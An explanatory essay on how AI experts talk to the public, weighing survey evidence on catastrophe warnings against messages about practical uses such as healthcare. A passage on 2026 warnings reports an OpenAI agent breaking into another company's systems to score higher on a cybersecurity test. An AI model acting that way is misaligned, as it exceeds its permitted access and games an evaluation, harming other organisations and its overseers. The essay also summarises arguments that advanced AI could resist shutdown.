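# Talking to the public about AI: warnings of catastrophe, practical uses, and what each does

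## Who talks to whom about AI, and what the public thinks

Public communication about artificial intelligence (AI) is what people who build, study or campaign on AI tell everyone else, including voters, patients, teachers, farmers and legislators. It has grown greatly since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI researchers disagree about how to do it. Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about how different messages affect the people who hear them, which researchers can test.

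### The speakers and their four positions

Nobody officially speaks for "the AI community". A journalist who uses the phrase may mean academic researchers, company scientists, chief executives or campaigners, and each group reaches the public differently. Academics give press interviews and lectures, testify to legislatures and sign open letters. Company scientists publish papers and blog posts and appear on podcasts, within whatever limits their employers set. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Chief executives have the largest audiences, which they reach through product launches, television and long essays, and they also have products to sell. Campaigners work mostly for non-profit groups, which buy advertisements, organise petitions and brief lawmakers.

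The roles overlap. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Professors, company scientists and chief executives all signed it. But the groups do not especially trust one another. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 AI experts for the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

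Four positions on how to talk to the public about AI recur in the debate. Some researchers want to say plainly that AI could cause human extinction or an equally permanent disaster (existential risk), because people cannot act on a danger they have not been told about. Some prefer to discuss use cases, meaning specific tasks that AI might do in a clinic, a classroom or on a farm, because people can judge those from their own experience. Others put present harms first, meaning damage that AI already does or is close to doing, such as bias, fraud, lost jobs or harm to children. Others think experts should listen before they explain. They doubt the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust a technology only because they know too little about it.

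### Framing, and how to measure its effect

All four positions involve a choice of frame, meaning which aspects of a subject a message stresses and so what the audience weighs. The same fact can be framed in quite different ways. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, 26% of US adults who use AI at work said a suitable task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI. One speaker could tell an audience that AI turns a four-hour job into a one-hour job and saves the worker three hours. Another could say that one employee with AI now does the work of four, and that the employer must decide what to do about the other three. The arithmetic is the same, but the first version leads listeners to think about time and the second about layoffs.

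Surveys that ask people which messages they have seen can't easily show whether the choice of message changes anyone's mind. People who already worry about AI read more alarming articles, so worry and alarming articles would go together even if the articles had no effect. A survey experiment avoids this problem. Researchers recruit, say, 1,000 people, and a computer randomly assigns each of them either to read a message or to join the control group, which reads nothing or a neutral text. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in age, politics, earlier opinions and everything else, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the message.

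The answers often sit on a seven-point scale. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, used one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison when they asked people how far they agree that they support research involving AI, from strongly disagree (1) to strongly agree (7). Theirs was an ordinary survey without any test messages, but it makes a convenient starting point. Their published percentages work out to an average of about 4.7, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of about 1.6. Suppose an experimenter had shown half of a similar sample a warning about extinction, and that those readers averaged 4.5. The usual analysis fits the equation

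answer = *a* + *b* × message + error

where "message" is 1 for people who read the warning and 0 for the control group. Then *a* is the control group's average, 4.7, and *b*, the coefficient, is −0.2.

A coefficient of −0.2 is small, and it could mean that one reader in five dropped a single point or that one in twenty dropped four. The estimate is also imprecise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.6, the standard error is about 0.1, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to zero. Message experiments need thousands of participants to estimate effects of this size precisely.

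Experimenters usually also report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the message had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant when that probability is below 5%. Measuring many outcomes, such as worry, trust, support for a law and willingness to donate, makes a false positive more likely. With 20 independent outcomes and a message that has no effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Adjusted p-values correct for this. The simplest method, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.01 among 20 outcomes becomes 0.2 and is no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. Researchers can also preregister a study by depositing a dated plan with their hypotheses,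 outcomes and analysis before they collect data. Readers can then check whether the researchers had planned to test the headline result or found it afterwards.

### What Americans think

People already have opinions about AI before they hear any message about it, and in the United States those opinions are mostly wary. Pew has the longest comparable series of surveys. Its latest results, published in August 2026 in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), come from a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel (*Attitudes about AI*, Pew Research Center, 2026). About half (52%) felt more concerned than excited, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer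 jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

Concern in that series stood at 37% in November 2021 (when the question was worded slightly differently) and 38% in December 2022. It reached 52% by early August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Almost all of the rise therefore happened within eight months. During that time ChatGPT found a mass audience and prominent scientists began warning of extinction on front pages, so the trend cannot separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, blames the industry's alternation between "fearmongering and out-of-touch outbursts" and reads the figures as proof that people trust AI less the more they see of it. The later years fit that reading poorly, because the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according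 to the news digest *Polls* (2026), while overall concern hardly moved.

Concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Estimates for single age groups are less precise than the total, but these shifts are large. A speaker who knows only that half the country is concerned would miss both.

Pew asks how people feel about AI, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports what they expect from it, based on a survey of 1,330 US citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Of those surveyed, 17% expected AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years to be positive, 42% expected it to be negative, and 32% expected it to be equally positive and negative. Most (65%) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72%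 of independents and 53% of Republicans. Even among the few who expected a very positive impact, 43% thought the government had done too little.

Opinion also depends heavily on which use of AI people are asked about. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected a positive impact on medical research, but only 19% on the economy and 14% on household utility costs. Anthropic (2026) found the same contrast in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. In that survey, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to it. The most recent result comes from an index that the news site Axios runs with the polling company CivicScience, which combines answers to six statements into a score from 0 to 100. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a score of 42, on the negative side, from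 over 7,300 US adults surveyed on October 1–26, 2026.

### My own use, or society?

In the Wisconsin survey, Eom and colleagues questioned 2,519 US adults on October 7–16, 2025. They first showed respondents a description of AI, with examples ranging from music recommendations and self-driving cars to the military, and then asked how risky and how beneficial AI will be for society, for the average American and for "you personally". The table gives the share who picked one of the top two of five answers.

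| AI's effect on… | Risky | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| the average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| you personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

*Source: Eom and colleagues.*

Perceived benefit barely changes from row to row, while perceived risk halves. On this evidence, people think AI is about as useful to themselves as to everyone else, but much more dangerous to society than to themselves. If that is right, someone who talks to a nurse about using AI for the nurse's own paperwork will meet less concern at the start than someone who talks about AI and the country.

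Other surveys show the same gap, though its size varies. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found a narrower one, with 40% expecting a negative effect on society and 31% expecting a negative effect on themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), from Elon University, found that 69% of US adults expect AI to weaken bonds between people, even though most users described their own experience in generally positive terms.

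*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a post by Second Raven, reports that people who had considered AI's effects on society viewed it less favorably than people who had thought only about its effects on individuals. The post opens with a 2025 poll by the company Ipsos, but this finding comes from Second Raven's own survey of 500 US adults on October 30, 2025. Respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement borrowed from Ipsos: "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." Overall, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been picturing. Some 36%, or about 180 people, had considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance. Of these, 31% agreed with the statement and 39% disagreed. Among the rest, who had thought only about individual effects, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed.

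Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind "entirely" determined their answers, but its design cannot show that. Respondents were not randomly assigned to think about society, and a person who already dislikes AI may well mention job losses when an interviewer asks for reasons. An experiment would prompt a random half of the sample to think about society first and then compare the two halves. The overall result also differs noticeably from the Ipsos result that Second Raven quotes, in which 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. The 62% and 31% are a good reason to run the experiment, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion.

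Differences in wording make countries just as hard to compare. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, asks Australians to weigh AI's potential benefits against its potential risks "to society". In its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Pew's measure of American concern rose by one point over the same two years. Worldwide, answers to the question about "products and services" became more positive. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that the share who see more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, although 52% also said such products made them nervous.

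### How far insiders are from the public

The people who talk to the public about AI see it very differently from their audience. McClain and colleagues at Pew asked 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year many of the same questions. To find the experts, they listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and invited those living in the US. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Fewer experts (39%) than members of the public (64%) expected there to be fewer jobs.

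The two groups held similar views on other matters. Among experts, 70% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions, and majorities worried more about too little regulation than too much. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, and they represent only the experts who replied. Among those experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of women.

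Second Raven suggests that experts and the public may be "reasoning about different things", with insiders thinking of their own tools and outsiders thinking of society. Pew's data suggest that this is not the full explanation. When Pew asked both groups about themselves, 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected to benefit from AI. That 52-point gap is wider than the 39-point gap over the country as a whole.

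Pew measured whether people think AI will be good or bad, while Sacher and colleagues looked at how much people think it will be able to do. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff in August 2026, and the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. The groups roughly agreed about what AI can do now. But 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and over half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then.

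Some of that gap may be an artefact. Anthropic's employees are unusually close to the technology and work for a company that sells it. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, adds that the public sample came from an opt-in online panel, and that the analysis left out the 12% to 21% of public respondents who answered "don't know" to a given question, an option the staff did not have. Public expectations also shifted, with the 39% rising to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September.

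Among both staff and US workers, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. So a speaker who convinces Americans that the insiders are right about AI's abilities may also convince them that mass unemployment is coming. A correlation in one survey cannot establish that, but it is a reason to doubt that closing the gap in expectations would make the public more enthusiastic.

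## The case for warning people plainly about catastrophe

People who warn the public about extinction think AI may kill everyone, and that experts who believe this should say so plainly. They don't expect their warnings to make anyone more enthusiastic about AI, and mostly don't want them to. One of them, a co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the position in a January 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University. The researcher thinks extinction "could be more likely than not" and that the main response should be to ban the development of more powerful AI systems by international agreement. The researcher also writes that other efforts to make society resilient "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

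### From the pause letter to the week of September 8

The first warning to reach a mass audience was an open letter published on March 22, 2023, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a pause if the companies would not stop by themselves. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, and the number of signatures eventually passed 30,000. No major laboratory paused. Anyone who shared the worry but doubted that a pause was the right response had a reason not to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, explained in Time magazine that he had not signed because he thought the letter understated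 the danger and proposed too little.

The one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published on May 30, 2023 calls "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, but proposes no remedies. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei). The Center kept the text to 22 words on purpose. According to its introduction, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. But because the statement is so short, a signature reveals little about the signer's views. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% could sign as easily as one who puts it at 90%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses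 that many of the signatories were independent of the industry and concludes that their warnings should be taken seriously, though a one-sentence text can hardly support a stronger conclusion.

Yudkowsky made the full case in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process produces drives nobody chose, and that a system far more capable than people would act on those drives, use up resources people need to live, and prevent anyone from switching it off. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the two argue that nobody would survive the first serious one here, so they want an international halt to development. They consider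 extinction nearly certain if development continues with anything like today's methods. People could sign the 2023 statement without believing that.

By July 2026 warnings were coming from inside the companies, in much milder words. An OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and the incident rattled even Altman, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of companies that build the most capable systems did not use the word "extinction", but warned of a "real risk" that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.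 Fortune (2026) explained that a central concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors. Such systems could pass unintended goals on to those successors.

The subject was back on front pages within two months. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, Coxon's previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reported that the post had 104 million views within a day. Semafor's *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) highlighted Coxon's warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes". Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written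 that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague of Coxon's, then agreed with Coxon in public. Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic. CBS News put his estimate in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The headline omitted that the estimate covered the next decade and that Hubinger considers "the risk from present models" low, a caveat reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also backed Coxon and said of the danger, "It was literally my day job to think about how to stop that." On September 12 Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing the growth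 of AI's abilities. According to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay on that week, Altman, Hassabis and Musk each endorsed Amodei's proposal, while President Trump denied being concerned about extinction and soon called such fears a hoax.

### The argument step by step

The people who issue these warnings differ about how likely disaster is, but they share a line of argument that goes roughly like this:

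1. Many of the people who build AI think it could cause extinction (a factual claim about what they believe).
2. People have a right to know what experts believe about a danger to their lives (a moral claim).
3. Governments act on such dangers only under public pressure (a factual claim).
4. A softened warning misleads (partly factual, because it depends on what listeners infer, and partly moral, because it treats a false impression as a kind of dishonesty).

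There is fairly good evidence that researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, but not that they expect it to. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of them said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) later reused the question's wording.

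An open question produced a different result. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, who answered "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Existential threats did not feature prominently. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation. A speaker can therefore honestly say that many AI researchers think this could happen, but not that it is what they fear most.

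Researchers' views on speed may have shifted since then. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the same UCL survey, carried out in the summer of 2024, four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers who took part in a survey published in autumn 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Wanting to slow down is a stronger position than rejecting top speed, so the larger share in the later survey suggests that views did shift. It is hard to tell how much, because different people answered different questions, and worried researchers may be more likely to fill in a survey about AI risk. "Slowing or stopping" also includes both people who would be content with a modest delay and people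 who want what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

The moral case for plain warning rests mainly on the right to know. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" conveys this well, since a few thousand people at a handful of companies are taking a risk with everyone's lives. A surgeon who thought an operation had a 10% chance of killing the patient would have to say so beforehand, however promising the operation. The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. Surgeons can usually point to records of earlier operations, but there are no records of earlier superintelligences, so a critic may reply that the duty to inform covers knowledge and not hunches. A patient can also refuse an operation, whereas a citizen cannot opt out of a technology that endangers the whole species. For advocates of plain warning, this second difference makes the duty stronger, because people who cannot refuse individually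 can only refuse together, and they need to know about the risk to do so.

The claim about governments is the weakest of the four, because "only" is too strong. The British government convened a summit on AI safety in 2023 without a mass movement behind it. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so an essay can reach the top of a government directly. The reasoning behind the claim is still sound enough. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and Connor Martin makes a similar point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. If companies can't stop by themselves and governments fear losing to rivals, voters are one of the few remaining forces that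 could change what they do.

Public opinion has also achieved little on its own so far. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of US adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway. Advocates can fairly answer that agreeing with a pollster does not yet amount to political pressure, but that means a warning has to do more than get people to agree with it.

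It isn't clear that the September warnings changed what people believe, though SmarterArticles argues that they did. In October 2025, 53% of US adults in a Yahoo News survey thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a POLITICO poll on September 13–15, 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday do so. But a person can see a moderate risk of something they think is unlikely, so the different wording could account for the whole ten-point difference.

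A softened warning can mislead people if they take mild words as a sign of mild concern. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, separately compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said people must coordinate to slow down in order "to survive". Someone who read only the statement, whose language Fortune called "notably careful and slightly vague", would learn that Gao wants better tools for pacing AI research, but not that Gao thinks survival is at stake. Still, the careful language allowed 1,171 people with different degrees of alarm to sign the same text, and it may accurately describe what they agree on. John Schulman, who also signed, valued the statement for helping to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Many people can create that more easily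 than one, so there is a case for both careful joint statements and blunter individual warnings, provided that signatories who believe more than the joint text contains also say so under their own names.

Soares has argued that softening warnings fails even as a tactic. In a 2025 online essay on courage in speaking about AI danger, he wrote that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they tend to dismiss the danger when an expert seems embarrassed by it and listen seriously when the expert treats it as an obvious problem. He bases this claim on experience, and experiments could test it.

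People who warn of catastrophe also have to be candid about disagreement among experts. If about half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk below 5%, an honest warning has to mention them. A speaker who doesn't soften the warning still misleads the audience by saying that "the experts" expect extinction.

### Objections and replies

Critics first ask where the probabilities come from. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports several estimates. Hubinger puts the risk above 10% within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% but named no period, so his estimate can't be converted to an annual risk. If the risk is the same every year, 10% in a decade is about 1% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)),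 and 70% in three years is about 33% a year (1 − 0.3^(1/3)). These two estimates, both from people at leading laboratories, differ by a factor of roughly thirty. Some of the gap must come from Williams's condition, and Hubinger's 10% is a minimum, but no shared method could produce both numbers from the same evidence.

The survey figures have a related weakness. Scientific American published the criticism that asking about extinction in itself pushes the answers towards alarm. The wording certainly matters. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how AI Impacts asked. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* surveyed 241 AI models, but their answers are not an independent check on human ones because such models learn from what people have written.

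Defenders reply that there are no past human extinctions to count, so estimates have to rest on judgement, and people still have to decide what to do. Their argument also doesn't need a precise number. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A 2% risk would still be ridiculously high, but a one-in-a-million risk would not, and other people's guesses won't persuade a critic who thinks the true figure is that low. The numbers are best understood as reports of how worried particular people are. Speakers who quote them should quote more than one and give the period and conditions each one covers.

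Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, raised the more personal objection that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. This is compatible with TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, which reports that Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic together, researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Six weeks gives Coxon little basis for judging whether Anthropic behaves responsibly. Hubinger, who still works there and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, deserves more weight on that question. Coxon's three years are ample support for the broader claim that people who build these systems fear them.

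Tenbarge regards such warnings as a way of building market hype, but makes a stronger point about their effect on the audience. After reposting a sceptical thread about the resignation, Tenbarge received "a flood of messages from anxious folks". People who felt fine had no reason to write, so we can't tell from the messages how common that reaction was. SmarterArticles describes a reaction closer to indifference, where people hear that AI may kill them and open a chatbot within the hour. Some warnings also give a frightened person much less to act on than others. Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property, which is no use to a listener who can't afford any. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a proposal in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be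 more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. It might not work, but it gives the listener something to support. Advocates of candour would add that doctors don't hide a diagnosis just because it will upset the patient.

Giving dates is risky, because AI researchers have damaged their reputation with predictions before. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer recalls that academics became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name for promising too much. Coxon told the BBC that disaster could come within two years in the worst case, and in one scenario within six months to a year. Such qualifications tend to get lost, as happened with Hubinger's headline, and if there has been no disaster by the autumn of 2027, someone will call the warning a failed prediction.

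Recent forecasts give some support to people who warn of catastrophe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. These predictions were about what AI would be able to do, so they show that people who expected rapid progress were right, but they can't show whether it leads to extinction.

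A safe period counts more against a warning that gave a higher probability of catastrophe. Suppose a listener thinks Hubinger's estimate, taken as exactly 10% over the decade, is as likely to be right as an estimate of 0.1%. If the decade passes safely, Bayes' rule lowers the listener's confidence in Hubinger's estimate from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. For Williams's 70%, the same calculation lowers confidence to about 23% after three safe years without regulation or a slowdown. Few people will do this arithmetic, and many will conclude after ten safe years that Hubinger was wrong. A speaker who gives the public a 10% figure should therefore add that it means the decade will probably pass without a catastrophe.

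## The case for talking about practical uses

People who would rather talk about practical uses think most of the public has questions such as whether to let software watch over an elderly parent in hospital, or what to say to a child who does homework with a chatbot. They think experts should answer these questions, which a warning that AI may end humanity within ten years doesn't do. Listeners can also test the answers themselves, as they can't with an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction. A nurse who hears that a program detects patients' falls can use it for a month, count the missed falls and false alarms, and decide whether the speaker was right.

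### Fei-Fei Li's complaint

The best-known advocate of this position is Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University whose team built ImageNet, a collection of some 15 million labelled images that helped to start the current AI boom in 2012. Li thinks public discussion exaggerates both the dangers and the benefits of AI. She considers the "doom and gloom" about generative AI overblown, according to Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*, and the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li* quotes her as more concerned about risks that are "here and now". *'Godmother of AI' wants everyone to have a place* (Brice, 2024) reported that she also dismissed claims of infinite production as hype.

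At a Bloomberg conference on June 2, 2026, Li said that anxiety about AI grows in "a vacuum of thoughtful public discourse" because "doomism" and utopian promises take up all the attention. CEOInterviews' *Fei-fei Li on AI public discourse* also includes her reason for caring about the void between these extremes, which is "where real people live" and look for answers. She gave no evidence that the extremes crowd out other subjects, or that people become anxious when nobody answers their questions. Pew's surveys offer little support for the claim about anxiety. American concern about AI has stayed almost level since August 2023, even though the predictions of doom and utopia have continued.

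Li put some of the blame on her own profession in an interview that Bloomberg published on August 19. "We've done a bad job communicating with the public," she said, according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI* (2026). She also warned that a backlash in the United States could hold the technology back worldwide, and that "everybody loses" unless the country shows a "positive path toward AI". Li attributed the more favourable views in many Asian countries to early education about AI. Early education may well contribute, but those countries also differ from the United States in economic growth, politics and much else, so comparing national averages can't isolate its effect.

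Li's point about education comes close to the deficit model, as did her remark to Frueh in spring 2024, in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, that a lack of proper education creates "despair and anxiety". She gave a different explanation in a longer interview for Bloomberg's The Circuit. According to *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), a Chinese account of that interview, she thinks the anxiety is about dignity and agency, which people gain when AI helps them do something they could not do before and lose when it is about to take their job. An honest account of what will happen to the job might help someone in that position, but a lesson on neural networks would not.

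The same article contrasts Li with Dario Amodei, who had said a few days earlier that warnings from AI leaders were not the main reason people fear AI. Amodei thought the industry deserved more criticism for not delivering the benefits it had promised. If he is right, talking about practical uses will achieve little until people have those benefits.

Li's favourite example is caring for the sick. She has looked after an ailing parent for three decades, and told Frueh that hospitals and families don't have enough people for the work. AI could alert staff when a patient falls, watch for changes in lab results, or answer patients' questions. Li doesn't think patients need to understand the software to trust it. She pointed out that most people don't know how ibuprofen works, but they take it because public and private bodies have tested it. She wants publicly funded researchers to do the same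 for AI. This position is stronger than a plea for optimism because it bases trust on tests that AI could fail.

### What to say instead

Scientists are also an audience for positive messages, as the computer security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders point out in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025). They cite a 2023 Arizona State University survey of 232 scientists, in which those more concerned than excited about generative AI in daily life outnumbered the more excited by nearly three to one. Schneier and Sanders agree with these scientists about the harms, and open their essay with deepfakes, exploited data workers and the industry's enormous use of energy. But they fear that researchers who could steer AI will decide it is a lost cause and leave it to others.

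Their remedy comes from the climate debate, where many people have argued that the public needs a path to a good outcome as well as a warning. They mention translation for neglected languages, software that helps lawmakers take in the views of many constituents, and the prediction of protein structures for drug discovery. They then ask scientists to criticize AI, by pushing for a more ethical industry and documenting harmful uses, but also to use it to help the communities they serve and to prepare universities and other institutions for its effects. The weak point in their argument is the claim that pessimism leads to withdrawal. The Arizona survey measured how scientists feel, not whether they have given up, and some of the most pessimistic people in the field, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, are also among its most persistent campaigners.

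*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) has a more detailed plan. Its nine authors, including the computer scientist David Patterson, interviewed two dozen experts, among them Barack Obama and the Nobel laureate John Jumper. They complain of a standoff between "accelerationists" and "doomers", ask what AI should do in employment, education, healthcare, media, government and science, and list 18 milestones for researchers.

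Cuéllar and colleagues would start by using AI to reduce drudgery. Doctors and nurses did not choose their careers to fill in insurance forms, and many teachers would rather spend time with students than on grading and records. In countries short of doctors, an AI "healthcare aide" could help nurses do more. For high-stakes uses, they want randomised controlled trials before wide deployment and monitoring afterwards, so a speaker who followed their advice would have results to report, including bad ones.

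They also offer an answer to the fear of losing jobs, which is the hardest subject for anyone with a positive message. The number of programmers in the United States grew 11-fold between 1970 and 2020 although each became far more productive, while productivity gains in farming cut the number of agricultural jobs to a quarter between 1940 and 2020. The difference lies in the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose AI makes workers *g* times as productive, and prices fall in proportion. With elasticity *ε*, sales grow by a factor of *g*^*ε*, and the number of workers needed changes by

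*g*^*ε* / *g* = *g*^(*ε* − 1)

If productivity doubles and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, employment rises by 41%. If the elasticity is 0.5, it falls by 29%. Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that developers should aim AI at fields with elastic demand. A speaker can use this to be more precise than "AI creates jobs", but the formula assumes that people still do the work. If AI systems write programs with little human help, demand for programs can grow without increasing demand for programmers.

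The paper mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a very wide range of tasks, but deliberately concentrates on current and near-term systems. In 2024 it could still say that no single system could both write a bedtime story and beat any human at Go. General-purpose systems have become much more capable since, so a speaker who sets AGI aside today leaves out more.

### Describing, promoting and denying

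Some software listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. A speaker can describe what it does, how often it omits or invents a symptom, and why the doctor must still read the draft. A speaker can also promote it and urge hospitals to buy it, or cite it as proof that AI poses no serious danger. People easily confuse these messages because all three count as positive about AI, but someone can accept the description and reject the other two.

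Schneier and Sanders mostly describe practical uses of AI rather than promote them. They call their examples "nascent and surely imperfect" and say they spend most of their time arguing for reform. Cuéllar and colleagues also describe uses, but with some promotion, since they say a secondary benefit of removing drudgery is that workers may use more AI later.

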